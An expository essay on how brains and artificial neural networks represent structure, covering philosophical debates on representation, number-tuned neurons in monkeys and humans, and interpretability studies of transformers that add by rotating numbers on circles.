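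Ramsey thinks that internal models can represent things because they stand in for the things they share a structure with. He thinks detectors don't represent anything because they merely pass on a signal, as a trigger does. He also thinks that neuroscience mostly posits detectors, and that its talk of representation is therefore a habit left over from older theories. The compass is a good counterexample to his claim about neuroscience. The bump stands in for the fly's heading when there is no landmark to see, it can be wrong, and the fly's turns depend on how the bump relates to the goal.

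The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro, however, argued in 2020 that models and detectors differ only in degree. A thermostat's metal strip bends further as the temperature rises, so its states have an order that matches the order of temperatures. A more elaborate device has more states and more relations among them, but no sharp line separates detectors from models.

They are right that the same thing can be both. When a landmark is visible, each bump position reliably occurs when the landmark is in a certain direction, so the compass is also a detector. But Artiga points out that this argument relies on the weakest definition of use. We could replace many detectors with a list of what to do in each state, which would leave out the relations among the states. For a fly with 16 possible headings and 16 possible goals, the list would need 256 entries. The steering circuit doesn't need a list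 because it compares the angles. Swapping two bump positions, as in the test above, would show the difference. There may be cases in between, but a difference of degree can still be important.

Morgan goes further and argues that anything that meets the conditions for a structural representation also meets those for a detector, and vice versa. He also argues that plants have structural representations. A plant's daily clock, for example, goes through a cycle of chemical states that matches the cycle of day and night, and it keeps running for a while in constant darkness. If a plant can use this match to prepare for dawn, structural representation is not distinctively mental.

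That is a problem for anyone trying to explain the mind by structural representation alone. It is less of a problem for the claim that the compass represents heading, since something can represent without thinking. Morgan argues that memory and imagination require a richer account of mental representations, and does not conclude that there are none.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that scientists have good reasons to describe such states as representations, but denies that content about the world is part of the computational theory itself. On her view, the theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. Talk of headings and goals is a *gloss*, which connects the mathematics to the task that scientists want to explain. In the fly's case, the theory would be that certain cells shift waves, add them and compare their positions. The gloss explains why this helps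 a fly walk in a straight line.

The tethered fly gives this view some support. Researchers can say that the bump tracks either the fly's virtual heading or the angle of a stripe, depending on what they are studying, without changing their account of the circuit. The offset also supports this view, because someone has to choose which direction counts as zero before a bump position can be described as "90 degrees", much as someone has to choose between centimetres and inches.

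But not everything in the gloss is a matter of choice. The fly stays on course because the angle between its bumps matches an angle in the world, and it would go astray without that match, whatever researchers were interested in. Egan can accept this as a causal fact but deny that it amounts to content. Shea and Millikan think that content consists of such facts together with the right history. The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour from the fly.

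Egan's view also leaves mathematical content in place. If the theory proper describes the circuit as adding vectors, then its waves of activity represent vectors even without the gloss, and vectors are as abstract as numbers.

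## Numbers in brains

A fly's compass represents directions, which are features of the space around the fly. Number is more abstract, because three dots, three sounds and three lollipops may have nothing in common except their number. Yet monkeys, crows and people all have neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular number of items.

### Neurons tuned to number

Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) showed two monkeys a display of one to five dots and, a second later, another display. The monkeys had to release a lever if both displays had the same number of dots. The researchers recorded from 352 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. The firing of 131 neurons (37 per cent) varied with the number of dots while the monkeys looked at the first display, and 111 (32 per cent) varied with it during the delay before the second. Each of these neurons fired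 most for one number and less for numbers further from it, so a neuron *tuned* to three fires less for two or four, and less still for one or five.

More dots usually cover a larger area, have a longer total outline and look more crowded. The researchers therefore made control displays that kept the total area, outline or density the same for every number. They also arranged the dots in a line or used different shapes. The monkeys did about equally well on all these displays without extra training, and the type of display affected few of the number-tuned neurons. These controls rule out many other things that the neurons' activity could represent, such as crowding, but not all of them.

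In monkeys that have practised number tasks for a long time, some neurons are tuned to number, each responding most strongly to a particular number of items. *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* (2013) found similar tuning in monkeys that had never learned a number task. Some prefrontal neurons are tuned both to the number of dots a monkey sees and to the number of sounds it hears, according to *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*.

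Researchers can record from single neurons in people only when patients need electrodes for medical reasons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded from 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while nine patients did simple sums with numbers from one to five, shown as dots or numerals. About 16 per cent of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots and 3 per cent to the value of the numeral, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. Only six neurons were tuned to both. A computer program trained on the activity of the tuned neurons identified the number of dots in 66 per cent of trials and the numeral in 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

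*Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022) reported neurons that distinguish addition from subtraction, whether the instruction is a word or a symbol. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) found neurons that respond to zero, both as an empty display and as a numeral.

### Weber's law

People can easily tell 5 dots from 10 at a glance, but not 25 from 30. According to *Weber's law*, the smallest difference we can reliably notice in a quantity is a fixed fraction of that quantity. The law holds approximately for weight, brightness and many other sensations, and for number when people don't have time to count. How easily we can tell two numbers apart without counting therefore depends on their ratio, not their difference.

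| Numbers | Difference | Ratio | Distance on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 16 and 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The last column uses logarithms to base 2, so each doubling is one step. Telling 8 from 10 is about as hard as telling 16 from 20, and easier than telling 10 from 12. Psychologists attribute this pattern to an *approximate number system*, or *number sense*, which people share with many animals. Six-month-old babies can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, and by nine months they can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 2 to 3.

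Tuned neurons could produce this pattern if their tuning curves were equally wide on the logarithmic scale. The response of a neuron tuned to the number p would then be

response(n) = exp(−(log n − log p)² / 2s²)

where s is the width, the same for every neuron. With s set at 0.6 steps, a neuron tuned to 4 responds to 3 dots at 79 per cent of its maximum and to 5 dots at 87 per cent. Although 3 and 5 are equally far from 4 in ordinary counting, 5 is closer in ratio. The response to both 2 and 8 is 25 per cent of the maximum.

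In *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) tested this by fitting symmetrical bell curves to the monkeys' choices and to the firing of their neurons. A perfect fit would score 1. For neurons responding to the first display, the average score was 0.72 on an ordinary scale and 0.89 on a logarithmic one. For the monkeys' choices, the scores were 0.93 and 0.98. A cube-root scale fit almost as well as the logarithmic one, so the data are clearer evidence that larger numbers are compressed to some degree than that the scale is exactly logarithmic.

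### Order, ratio and "one more"

The activity of the tuned neurons preserves the order of the numbers, since neighbouring numbers produce similar activity and distant ones do not. If the tuning is logarithmic, the activity also preserves ratios, because the patterns for 2 and 4 overlap as much as those for 4 and 8.

But the logarithmic scale does not preserve exact succession, the relation between each whole number and the next. The distance from 1 to 2 is one step, but from 2 to 3 it is 0.58 of a step, and from 8 to 9 only 0.17. Addition isn't simple either, because moving a fixed distance along the scale corresponds to multiplying, as on a slide rule. Children who can't yet count reliably can still roughly add groups of dots, so their brains must combine the quantities in some other way.

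As with the rods, ratios do not fix the unit, so we could not tell from a pattern of ratios alone whether a state stands for 3 or 6. We can tell from the state's causal connection to the world, because certain neurons fire most in response to displays of three dots, not six. What the state represents therefore depends on both shared structure and causal connection.

### Does the number sense represent numbers?

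Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that such an imprecise system represents numbers at all. Susan Carey argues that it obscures the step from each number to the next, which is essential to the whole numbers. Rafael Núñez holds that a system representing eight would treat it as categorically different from seven, not just as probably different. He calls the rougher ability "quantical". Tyler Burge suggests that the system represents *pure magnitudes*, quantities that are as yet neither countable, like apples, nor continuous, like lengths.

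Clarke and Beck reply in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* that representing something imprecisely is still representing it. A person's weight is exact, but we can represent it as "about 110 kilograms". We can also think about water without knowing that it is H₂O, so we can represent a thing without being sensitive to all its essential properties. On their view, the number sense and a numeral can refer to the same number in different ways, much as a clock with hands and a digital clock both represent the time.

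Their positive argument starts from Frege's point about the pile of cards, that things have a number only relative to a way of counting them, whereas their total weight is the same however we count. The number sense is sensitive to the way of counting. When thin lines join dots into pairs, like dumbbells, people see fewer items. A small gap in each line greatly reduces the effect, though it hardly changes the area. Pure magnitudes would not explain this, because they include quantities such as weight that don't depend on how we count.

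This also helps with the problem that numbers cause nothing. Clarke and Beck claim that we perceive some apples as seven in number, much as we perceive a door as red, not that we perceive the number seven itself.

They argue that the system also represents ratios of whole numbers. In one experiment, six-month-old babies saw displays with four times as many blue pellets as yellow shapes until they lost interest. The total number of items varied between displays. The babies looked longer when the ratio changed to two to one. In another experiment, babies who liked pink lollipops saw one jar with 16 pink and 4 black lollipops and a second with 24 pink and 96 black. An experimenter hid one lollipop from each jar in a cup, and the babies preferred the cup from the first jar, although the second jar had more pink lollipops. The babies could have compared areas of colour in the lollipop experiment,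 but the pellet experiment controlled for area.

Gallistel and Rochel Gelman had gone further, arguing that the system represents all the real numbers, including irrational ones such as the square root of 2, because it uses continuous quantities in the brain. Clarke and Beck point out that a digital computer represents whole numbers with continuous voltages, so a continuous physical quantity doesn't have to represent a continuous range of numbers. They also know of no behaviour that would require an animal to represent the square root of 2.

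*The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) objects that a sensory relation to *multitudes* (the many objects themselves) can explain the same findings without bringing in numbers. Another objection concerns errors, such as a monkey taking nine dots for eight. If the monkey's brain represents "exactly eight", it is wrong, but if it represents "about eight", it may be right. That looks like a difference in what the brain represents, not just in how. Clarke and Beck leave open whether the content is a single number, a range or a spread of probabilities, and they admit that they have no general theory of content that would settle the matter.

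There is good evidence that the system represents how many things there are, rather than their area or weight. It is less clear that any of its states represents exactly eight. Babies' sensitivity to ratios also does not show that they represent a fraction as a number in its own right, which they could compare with 3 or add to it.

### Tuning without training

In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues tested an untrained artificial neural network that had the design of a well-known image-recognition system but random connection strengths. They showed it pictures of dots, with controls like those in the monkey experiments. Some units responded most to particular numbers of dots, and their tuning followed Weber's law.

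They traced the tuning to simpler units whose responses only rise or only fall as dots are added. A tuned unit could, for example, add together one response that rises and then levels off and another that starts level and then falls.

| Dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falling unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The third unit is tuned to three. In a large random network, some units will have suitable connections by luck.

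Brains also contain neurons whose responses rise or fall as the number of items increases. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found monkey neurons with graded responses to between 2 and 32 items, and suggested that such neurons might provide input to those tuned to particular numbers. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) reports that 191 of 467 pigeon neurons were sensitive to number, all with broadly rising or falling responses rather than peaks at particular numbers.

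A random network does nothing useful with its number-tuned units. A researcher can train a second program to read them, but then that program is the consumer of the information, and the units themselves no more represent three than tree rings do before someone counts them. Tuning shows that information about number is available to anything able to read it, but not that the system itself uses the information.

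### Evidence of use

In the monkey experiments, the neurons' activity was related to what the animals did. When the monkeys misjudged a display, neurons fired for the number they were tuned to at only 85 per cent of the usual rate while the display was visible and 72 per cent during the delay. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) followed activity in the prefrontal cortex from the presentation of the numbers to the decision. As the trial went on, a signal appeared that distinguished "same number" from "different number" regardless of the numbers or the movement the monkey had to make, so the brain was evidently comparing the two quantities.

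In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) showed two monkeys either one to five dots or an Arabic numeral they had learned, and the monkeys then released a handle that many times. Of 247 neurons in part of the parietal cortex, 85 were tuned to the number while the monkeys planned their movements. A program trained only on neural activity from dot trials identified the number in 60 per cent of numeral trials, so the two formats produced similar activity.

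When a monkey made one movement too many, neurons tuned to the number it made were more active than when it correctly made one fewer. A program could also use neural activity from before the first movement to predict, better than chance, whether the monkey would make one movement too many, one too few or the right number.

This is good evidence that the activity is part of how the monkeys produce the right number of movements, but it is still a correlation, and the neurons might reflect a decision made elsewhere. Intervening on the neurons, as in the experiment on the fly's goal signal, would be a stronger test. If researchers activated neurons tuned to four while a monkey was looking at two dots, the monkey should make about four movements. Activating neurons tuned to three should shift its behaviour less. If only the connection between each neuron and its own number mattered, and not the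 order of the numbers, the results might not show this pattern.

### Storing a quantity

Comparing displays shown a second apart requires memory. Gallistel has long argued that the standard theory of memory cannot explain how brains store quantities for later arithmetic. An ant looking for food can keep track of its position by adding each stretch of its walk to a running total. An animal estimating how often food appears in a place has to divide the number of finds by the time it has spent there. Some of these quantities come from the past, so the brain must have stored them in a form it can add or divide. A computer stores such quantities in registers and memory, and Gallistel thinks the brain needs something that does the same job, probably molecules inside neurons.

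The standard theory is that learning strengthens or weakens *synapses*, the connections between neurons. Gallistel objects that the strength of a synapse combines several facts. Suppose a tone comes before a puff of air, and each pairing strengthens a synapse by 2 units if the delay is short and by 1 unit if it is long. Ten pairings with a short delay and twenty with a long one both add 20 units, so the brain could not recover the delay from the strength.

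Defenders of synaptic memory can answer that the information lies in *which* synapses have changed. If different fibres become active at different times after the tone, the brain can store the delay between tone and puff by changing only the synapses that were active just before the puff. A group of synapses can then store a quantity that the strength of a single synapse could not. For this to work, the cell's input must vary suitably over time.

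### A time interval in one cell

Researchers can test this by training an animal to blink. If a puff of air to the eye repeatedly follows a tone after a fixed delay, the animal learns to blink just before the puff. The learning depends on *Purkinje cells*, large neurons in the cerebellum that normally fire 50 to 100 times a second and inhibit the neurons that produce the blink. After training, the tone makes a Purkinje cell briefly stop firing, which allows the blink.

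Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, replaced the tone and the puff with electrical stimulation of the two kinds of fibre that lead directly to a ferret's Purkinje cells. The input no longer had a pattern that could mark different moments after the first stimulus, but the cells still learned the delay between the two stimuli. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, a cell's firing reached its lowest point about 75 milliseconds before the expected second stimulus, across different delays. For a delay of 300 milliseconds, the low point would come about 225 milliseconds after the first stimulus.

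The timing persisted when the researchers blocked signals from neighbouring inhibitory neurons, but blocking one type of receptor on the Purkinje cell disrupted the pause. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022) concludes that the cell itself measures the delay, stores it and turns it into a pause.

This is strong evidence against the view that all learned timing depends on patterned input and changes in synaptic strength, but it does not rule out storage at synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that chemical changes at each synapse could record the delay, so a synapse could store the memory in something other than its strength. The mechanism is still unknown, and an intact animal might also use patterned input when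 it learns from a real tone.

The experiments are stronger evidence for Gallistel's claim that a cell can store a duration than for his claim about arithmetic. An alarm set for seven minutes can go off on time without being able to add seven to another number. Similarly, the experiments show that a Purkinje cell reproduces its delay, but they do not show that the brain can add that delay to another one or divide by it.

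### Counting and numerals

An approximate sense of number cannot explain how people know that 9 is exactly one more than 8. With small groups, people can tell how many objects there are without counting. The University of Bonn reports that in a later study, 17 patients judged whether a brief display had an odd or even number of dots, and they made almost no mistakes with up to four. Some psychologists think a separate system keeps track of a few individual objects.

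For larger numbers, children learn a list of words in a fixed order, match one word to each object and take the last word as the answer. Eventually they understand that each word means one more than the word before. The step from "eight" to "nine" is then as definite as the step from "one" to "two", unlike on the logarithmic scale. Written numerals extend the list by a rule, so people can write a number they have never seen before and know which comes next. Adults in communities without words for exact numbers can compare large groups approximately but have trouble with exact amounts.

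Researchers disagree about what the number sense contributes to precise number concepts. Kutter and colleagues suggest that numerals get their meaning when children link them to approximate quantities. In their recordings, neurons tuned to numerals were more selective than neurons tuned to numbers of dots, but still responded slightly more to nearby numbers, which could be a trace of that link. Clarke and Beck doubt that precise number concepts come from the approximate system, because the two differ so much in format and precision. The small overlap between the numeral neurons and the dot neurons fits Clarke and Beck's view better, though recordings from other brain regions might show more overlap.

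Linking symbols to quantities does not seem to be enough to represent exact numbers. The monkeys that Seidler and colleagues trained made the right number of movements on about 96 per cent of trials with the numeral 1, but on only about 44 per cent with the numeral 5 and somewhat fewer with five dots. Some of these errors may have come from losing track of the movements rather than misreading the numeral, but a memorised list of number words would have helped the monkeys keep track.

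## A neural network that adds

Researchers can record from only a small fraction of a monkey's neurons at once and can control even fewer. In an artificial neural network, they can read and change any internal value, so they can test directly whether the network uses a structure that its states share with the numbers it adds.

Most of the networks in this section are *transformers*, the type of network used in most current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or numerals, as input. It replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, and then transforms these lists in a series of layers. *Attention* layers move information from one token's position to another's, and ordinary layers of artificial neurons process each position separately.

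### Adding by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised the sums for these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Each number was a separate token with no built-in relation to the others, so the network could have learned that 6 comes after 5 only from the sums.

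The trained network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotating. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the *Clock algorithm*. On a clock face with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, we turn through 150 degrees and then 270 degrees, which makes 420. A full turn is 360 degrees, so we end up at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is 5 + 9 modulo 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the circle handles the wrap-around, so no separate step has to subtract 12.

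The mapping from numbers to points on the circle is

f(n) = exp(2πin/p)

where p is the number of hours and f(n) is the point that we reach by turning through n/p of a full circle. These points are complex numbers, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Therefore

f(a + b) = f(a) × f(b)

so f is a homomorphism from addition to multiplication. If p is 12, it sends 2, 14 and 26 to the same point. If we start from the numbers modulo p instead of all whole numbers, it is an isomorphism onto p evenly spaced points.

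The network stores each point as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Writing w for 360/p degrees, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. Combine them into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

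In the clock example, 5 has the coordinates (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 has (0, −1). Step 2 gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. In step 3, the answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 hours, neighbouring points are only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids near ties by using several circles at once. On a circle with *frequency* k, adding 1 moves the point k places round instead of one. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −2.

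Multiplying every number by k is an automorphism of addition modulo 113, so the circles are five relabellings of the same structure. There are 112 such automorphisms. As with the eight-bit adder, correct sums alone therefore don't determine which token stands for 1, and the researchers' labels are needed to settle it.

To test whether the network used these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its calculations, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

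### One circle, two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use the same circle differently, averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. They called this the *Pizza algorithm*. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 5 and 9 lies halfway between the centre and 7 o'clock. The averages for 6 and 8, and for 0 and 2, lie on the same line through the centre, from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its average on this line. Each of the other possible sums has its own line, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line nearest to the average.

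This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues' networks added modulo 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. One Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when restricted to a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three circles, which partly compensated for one another's weaknesses.

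Both kinds of network map numbers to points in the same way. Finding the circle therefore shows which structure a network's states share with the numbers, but not how the network uses that structure to compute. Networks also differ in how many frequencies they learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm they have in common.

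We can also miss a structure by looking for the wrong relations. Transformers that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a complicated mixture of all frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture is simple if we arrange the numbers by their logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers adds their exponents, as on a slide rule, and the network can add exponents on a clock.

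### Helices in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary addition, which does not wrap around, in three language models trained mostly on text. They looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a model's state for a number is well described by positions on a straight line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the line increases with the number. For 37, the position on the circle with period 10 is 7, and the position on the circle with period 2 is "odd". A line combined with a circle makes a *helix*, the shape of a coiled spring.

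To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's state for one number with the helix's approximation of its state for another. For example, when the model is adding 12 and 5, replacing its state for 12 with the helix's approximation for 37 should raise the score of the answer 42. In GPT-J, inserting the real state raised the score of the corresponding answer by up to 8.3 points, depending on the layer. The helix raised it by up to 7.2, a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. Removing the helix from the state damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole state.

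A helix is flexible enough that it might fit anything, so as a further control the researchers fitted one to the numbers in random order. Inserting this shuffled helix had no effect on the answers. Labels chosen to fit the states of a rock would be no better than the shuffled helix.

The models probably also represent numbers in other ways, because the helix did worse than the statistical summary when they had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, because a helix for the sum appears just before the answer. This is weaker evidence, since the Pizza algorithm also produces a point at the angle of the sum.

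Models' mistakes offer another hint. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small language models thousands of multiplications. When the model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in being odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent expected by chance. We would expect this if the model stored whether a digit is odd or even separately from the exact digit. However, the Llama and Gemma models they tested did not show this pattern, and the researchers did not look inside any of the models.

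### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months of the year as a circle, in calendar order. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, not by rotating around this circle. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

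The researchers tested this by copying part of the model's state from one question to another. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions into addition problems produced the predicted number, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both lead to March.

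Feucht and colleagues then fitted circles to the model's states in addition problems and used them to change its answers about months. The answer to "What is four months after March?" depends on the sum 3 + 4 = 7, so moving the state to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the signal ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the state probably matter too. They also found 28 neurons that contribute to all these tasks, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the layer that does the adding.

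The model's circle of months is isomorphic to the calendar's cycle of months, but this calculation does not seem to use the circle. At the point where the model combines 6 and August, the researchers found no circle for the resulting month, and one appeared only several layers later. This is the kind of case Shea had in mind when he required a system to exploit an isomorphism. But there is good reason to say that the state for 14 represents the number fourteen, because that explains why it leads to "14" in one context and "February" in another.

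### Structure that is present but not readable

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a circle with period 10 is not necessarily evidence that a model represents the last digit of a number. They measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 repeat with each period. Every system they examined had clear peaks, or *spikes*, at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older methods that give each word a single vector. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had these spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

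Fu and colleagues then trained a *linear probe* to identify the last digit. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding for each possible digit and picks the digit with the highest sum. They rated the probes using Cohen's kappa, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. They trained three language models of about the same size on the same text. The probe scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a newer design. On an *LSTM*, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer.

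A simple formula from their proof explains how this can happen. A number can be written as r + 10m, where r is its last digit and m is the number formed by the other digits, so 23 has r = 3 and m = 2. A system could represent this number by the single value r + Bm, where B is a constant.

| Number | 3 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if B = 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.02 | 3.02 | 0.03 |
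| Value if B = 3.001 | 3.000 | 3.001 | 6.001 | 6.002 | 9.002 | 9.003 |

In both rows, the values of numbers ending in 3 are on average 3 higher than those of numbers ending in 0. The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on the average value for each last digit, so it is the same in both. In the first row, every number up to 999 that ends in 3 has a value between 3 and 4, and a linear probe can easily pick them out. In the second, numbers with different last digits are mixed together all along the scale, so the probe does little better than chance.

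The last digit is still recoverable from the second row. The thousandths give m, so for 6.002, m is 2, and subtracting 2 × 3.001 leaves 0. But this requires a reader more complicated than a weighted sum. A system's states can therefore have a structure that is useless to any part of the system that can only take weighted sums. In the LSTM, the differences between last digits were similarly small compared with other variation in the same directions.

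Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number was. A transformer trained on this text still developed the spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The spikes require only how common each number is, while a readable last digit depends on which words and other numbers appear nearby. Fu and colleagues warn against inferring from spikes alone that a model has learned modular arithmetic. This does not undermine the main result of Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the frequencies from their network and saw it fail. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information, just as number tuning did not show this in the untrained network.

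### Swapping parts of a calculation

*Causal abstraction* is a general theory of how interventions can show which algorithm a network follows. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable:

map(result of changing the network) = result of making the matching change in the algorithm

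This is the square diagram for the register again, with interventions added.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, then the second, and compares the results. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the network answers "no" because only the first pair matches.

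An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's state with the state that the same part would have for a different input. Here, we could take an input whose second pair is two triangles, and copy over only the state of the part that supposedly represents whether the second pair matches. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. The experiment with 6 + 8 and February was a test of this kind.

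In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own neurons. The same neurons may carry the results for both pairs, in different combinations. Researchers therefore first look for new coordinates in which each variable is separate. Rotating the coordinates was enough in a network that had learned the shapes task from examples. Changing coordinates in this way is more permissive than Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own region of space, and it raises the question of which changes to allow.

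### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible change of coordinates, the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different states.
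- Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.

The trick resembles Chalmers's paper strip, which recorded every input. Under the second assumption, each layer of the network also records the complete input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the input from the state, run the algorithm on that input and label the state with the result. When a swap should change the answer, the mapping can select a state that makes the rest of the network produce the new answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Unlike Putnam's theorem about rocks, which covered only what actually happened, this theorem also covers what would happen under interchange interventions.

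The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply the name "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, and trained a second network to find the new coordinates. Interchange intervention accuracy then reached 100 per cent even on untrained language models with random connection strengths, so the second network had evidently learned the task itself.

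The theorem establishes that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. In the shapes task, the researchers also tried an unlikely algorithm that copies the first shape and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every mapping they tried, which they attributed to the limited capacity of the network doing the mapping.

### Simple mappings

The most obvious reply is to allow only *linear* mappings, such as rotations. The circles in the Clock algorithm meet this restriction, because a weighted sum gives each coordinate. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the language model's actual ability during training, as it should in a good test.

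But networks can also store information in ways that no linear mapping reveals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols in layers, like an onion. They know of no such case for a causal variable in a large language model trained on text, so restricting the test to linear mappings may be reasonable in practice. But because the test assumes that networks store information in a way a linear mapping can reveal, it cannot confirm that they do.

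Another approach is to measure how complex the mapping has to be. Sutter and colleagues followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. A mapping network with eight layers gave nearly perfect results at every stage, even before training began. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only after the model had begun to learn the task. This makes sense if the mapping has to do whatever part of the computation the model can't yet do. The amount of computation left to the mapping is a useful measure, but there is no agreed rule for how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

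### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible mapping, since we can use the mapping to control the network. But they argue that not every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, we can expect the child to compare pairs of arrows too. A mapping tailored to the examples we have already seen doesn't support such a prediction.

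Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A mapping they trained had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, though it worked on new sentences with familiar names. Passing a test on new examples is therefore not enough if they are too similar to the old ones. The helix generalizes better. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to some numbers and tested it on others with no meaningful loss, and fitting it did not require knowing the sums.

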